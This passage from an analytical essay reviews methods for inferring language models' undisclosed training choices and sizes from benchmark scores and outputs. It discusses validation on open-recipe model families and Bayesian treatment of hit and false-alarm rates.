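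This is good evidence that training choices affect scores in ways that size alone doesn't explain. But inferring those choices from scores is much harder. Even when the design choices were known, predictions of HumanEval scores were typically off by about 7 points, only one point less than without them. A model that scores 5 points higher than predicted could therefore easily have an ordinary training recipe.

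The study also left out post-trained models, and 17 of its 92 models were versions of Pythia. Unless the researchers kept families together when they split the models for testing, most Pythia models were tested with a predictor fitted partly on other Pythia models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a predictor with an average error of 1.99 points across 66 tasks, and reports that it also works on unseen model families. However, this predictor extrapolates from a model's scores and prediction errors earlier in training, which outsiders don't have for closed models.

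### Working back from outputs to training

Researchers have inferred hidden training choices from models' outputs since at least 2017. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh and colleagues trained 10,000 small networks to recognise handwritten digits, varying the number of layers, the optimisation algorithm, the training data and other attributes. They then trained another network to infer 12 of these attributes from a digit network's responses to 100 images. Its average accuracy was 73% when given the probability of every digit and 40% when given only the top answer for each image, compared with 35% by chance.

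That drop is a bad sign for benchmark totals, which contain even less information than individual answers. The comparison is somewhat pessimistic, because nearly all the networks gave the same correct top answers, while language models differ more on hard benchmarks. When Oh and colleagues also tested their methods on networks unlike those used for fitting, such as deeper ones, the methods lost between 8% and 36% of their advantage over chance.

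Rane's 64% is the most encouraging result with language models, and Rane achieved it without access to token probabilities. But 4 of the 13 errors were confusions between code and mathematics, which is less encouraging for anyone interested in coding. The interval is also wide, from 42% to 86% when Rane resampled whole datasets. Each fine-tune used data from only one domain, whereas a commercial developer mixes data from many, which should make an emphasis on any one domain harder to detect.

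Other methods estimate the proportions of different types of text in pretraining data. Liu and colleagues had base models write from an empty prompt, sorted the output by type and compared it with the real training data. The correlation was 0.92 for web text, 0.68 for code and 0.37 for books. Judging by the reported p-values, the test covered about 28 models, but they were trained on only three corpora, so they provide much weaker evidence than 28 independent models would. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) used a similar approach on models trained on a corpus with known proportions and roughly recovered most of them. *Data Proportion Detection for Optimized Data Management for Large Language Models* (2024) also works from generated text, but describes its estimates as preliminary.

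*Data Mixture Inference* (2024) instead examines tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. It estimates that code made up 63% of the data used to train GPT-3.5's tokenizer, which may differ from the data used to train the model. The survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) describes this line of work as the "inverse" of designing a mixture.

No published study appears to have predicted a specific post-training choice from benchmark scores alone, for whole model families left out of the fitting, and then checked the predictions against the public training record. Until one does, the method's hit rate and false-alarm rate are unknown.

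### Inferring model size as a trial run

Two studies have tried something similar for model size, which many developers also withhold. Li asked models 1,400 questions about facts of increasing obscurity, reasoning that a model needs parameters to store facts it can't work out. Li then fitted the relationship between accuracy and size on 93 open models. When Li left each model out of the fit and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size.

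*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) measured how well models predict the next word of 37 well-known texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Nikolić used PCA to reduce the resulting 444 accuracy figures per model to one number, then converted that number into a size. When Nikolić left out each model in turn and estimated its size from the others, all 19 estimates for ordinary open models were within a factor of two of the actual size.

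The method did much worse on 16 mixture-of-experts models, where only seven estimates were within a factor of two. It estimated 198 billion parameters for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion. Nikolić anticipated this problem and reports only lower bounds for closed models. Still, an analyst who had seen only the first 19 results would have trusted the method far too much.

For GPT-4.1, a closed model, the formula gives 122 billion parameters (with a reported lower bound of 111 billion), while Li's estimate is about 2.2 trillion. The estimates differ by a factor of 18, even though both methods passed their main checks on open models.

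Post-training can also distort such estimates. Li's method gives an estimate of about 1.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 236 billion for Claude Opus 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals to answer, not to a smaller model. Before fitting the formula, Li had removed open models that refused unusually often or that post-training had degraded, so the validation was unlikely to reveal this problem. Predicting a training choice is probably harder than predicting size, because size has a strong and fairly regular effect on factual knowledge.

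### Open-recipe families available in late 2026

Testing the inference on a model requires a public record of its training as well as downloadable weights. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scores disclosure about pretraining on 24 indicators. Llama 3.1 meets eight of them, Qwen 3 meets five, and Gemma 3 meets four.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) names only OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 as completely open in pretraining, midtraining and post-training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) and *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) add two recent releases to that list, and both describe public data, code and checkpoints from each stage of post-training. *Puro-2B* (2026) lists several smaller open-recipe projects.

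| Family | Size in parameters | Use in a test |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 1 to 32 billion | Choices at every stage |
| OLMo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Choices at every stage |
| Apertus 1.5 | Two final models | Choices at every stage |
| Instella-MoE | 16 billion, 2.8 billion active per token | Choices at every stage, in a mixture-of-experts model |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | Documented data mixtures |
| YuLan-Mini | 2.4 billion | Documented data mixtures |
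| Pythia | 14 million to 12 billion | Pretraining choices only |

There are fewer independent cases here than there seem to be. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 come from the same developer. *SwaFlow* (2026) describes another fully open suite, but its models were trained on OLMo 3's pretraining corpus and instruction data, so it adds little evidence about different recipes. That leaves about five developers for a test of post-training choices. Even five correct predictions out of five would give a 95% interval for accuracy of 48% to 100%.

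Researchers can create more test cases by repeating post-training with different data. *WildTrace* (2026) describes reruns of OLMo 3's three post-training stages at the 7-billion-parameter size, using 2.15 million examples for instruction tuning, 260,000 preference pairs and 170,000 reinforcement learning samples. Varying the share of code in such reruns would produce dozens of models for a blind test, each with a known share. But all the models would share one base, so the test would measure how well the method works on OLMo 3 but not on an unfamiliar model family.

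The choice of comparison cases also matters. Shi and colleagues tested methods for detecting whether a passage was in OLMo 2's training data, matching training and unseen passages for wording and, where possible, date and quality. The best methods ranked a training passage above an unseen one only 68% of the time. When the two sets differed in other ways, a method's score could shift by up to 42 percentage points. A test of training choices could go wrong in the same way if, for example, all the coding-heavy families were also the newest.

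A rule that passed on these families might still fail on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The open models are much smaller than leading closed models probably are, and their scores on agentic tests may be too low to reveal a coding emphasis. Their developers also have far less computing power for reinforcement learning. Longer reinforcement learning changed OLMo 3's score profile considerably, so a rule fitted to short runs could be wrong about much longer ones. Closed developers may also use methods that no open project has tried, which would leave no examples of those methods to fit the rule to.

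### What a positive result is worth

Suppose a future test nevertheless establishes a hit rate h of 80% and a false-alarm rate f of 25%. How much a positive result should change an analyst's mind also depends on the prior p, the probability they gave the choice before seeing the scores. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability is

p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

With a prior of 30%, this is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.175), or about 58%.

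| Prior | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 3% |
| 30% | 58% | 10% |
| 60% | 83% | 29% |

A developer's statements, or how common the choice is among documented recipes, can suggest a prior. If that prior is 10%, a positive result is still more likely to be wrong than right.

*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) tests whether a company used private documents in reinforcement learning by planting signals that should change the trained model's behaviour. On one dataset, the test detected 67% of the violating models with a false-alarm rate of 10%. The paper reports that 87% of positive results were correct, but half the models in the experiment were violators. If only one company in ten broke the rule, about 43% of positive results would be correct. The test also had the advantage of planted signals, which an observer of benchmark scores doesn't have.

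False positives are a bigger problem when an analyst tests many possible choices. If an analyst tests 20 choices and the developer made two of them, the same rates (80% true positives and 25% false positives) give an expected 1.6 correct positives and 4.5 false ones. If the tests are independent, there is a 99% chance of at least one false positive. Readers can't allow for this if the analyst publishes only the most striking result and doesn't mention the other 19 tests.

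A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but also lowers the hit rate. To keep the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 independent tests at 25%, each test needs a false-alarm rate of about 1.4%. If the test statistic follows a normal distribution with the same spread whether or not the developer made the choice, the hit rate falls from 80% to about 25%. A positive result then raises a prior of 10% to about 66%, but the test misses three-quarters of the choices that developers made. Naming one or two choices in advance is usually better.

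### How to word the conclusion

The wording of a conclusion should match the evidence. In this scale, each step also requires the evidence for the steps above it.

| Conclusion | Additional evidence required |
|---|---|
| The families differ | Matched test settings, and a difference larger than chance would produce when models that share a recipe count only once |
| Training probably explains the difference | The difference persists on new questions and formats, and after adjusting for general capability, size and date |
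| Consistent with choice X | The analyst predicted the pattern from X before seeing the scores, and experiments with X produced it on several open base models |
| Choice X is the best-supported cause | A rule tested on whole held-out families beats the baseline, and evidence beyond the scores favours X over shared ancestry, pretraining and other named causes |

In the last step, the analyst should also state the prior, the false positive and false negative rates, and the number of training choices tested. Comparing two releases built from the same base model would be especially useful here, because it can rule out pretraining as the cause of differences in their scores.

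The evidence that Claude's advantage in software engineering comes from an emphasis on agentic coding nearly reaches the third step. Epoch AI suggested this explanation in its original analysis, and the advantage persisted in later models. But nobody has shown that such an emphasis produces the same pattern on several open base models. The fourth step is further from being met, since no tested rule exists and extra code in pretraining could also have produced the advantage.
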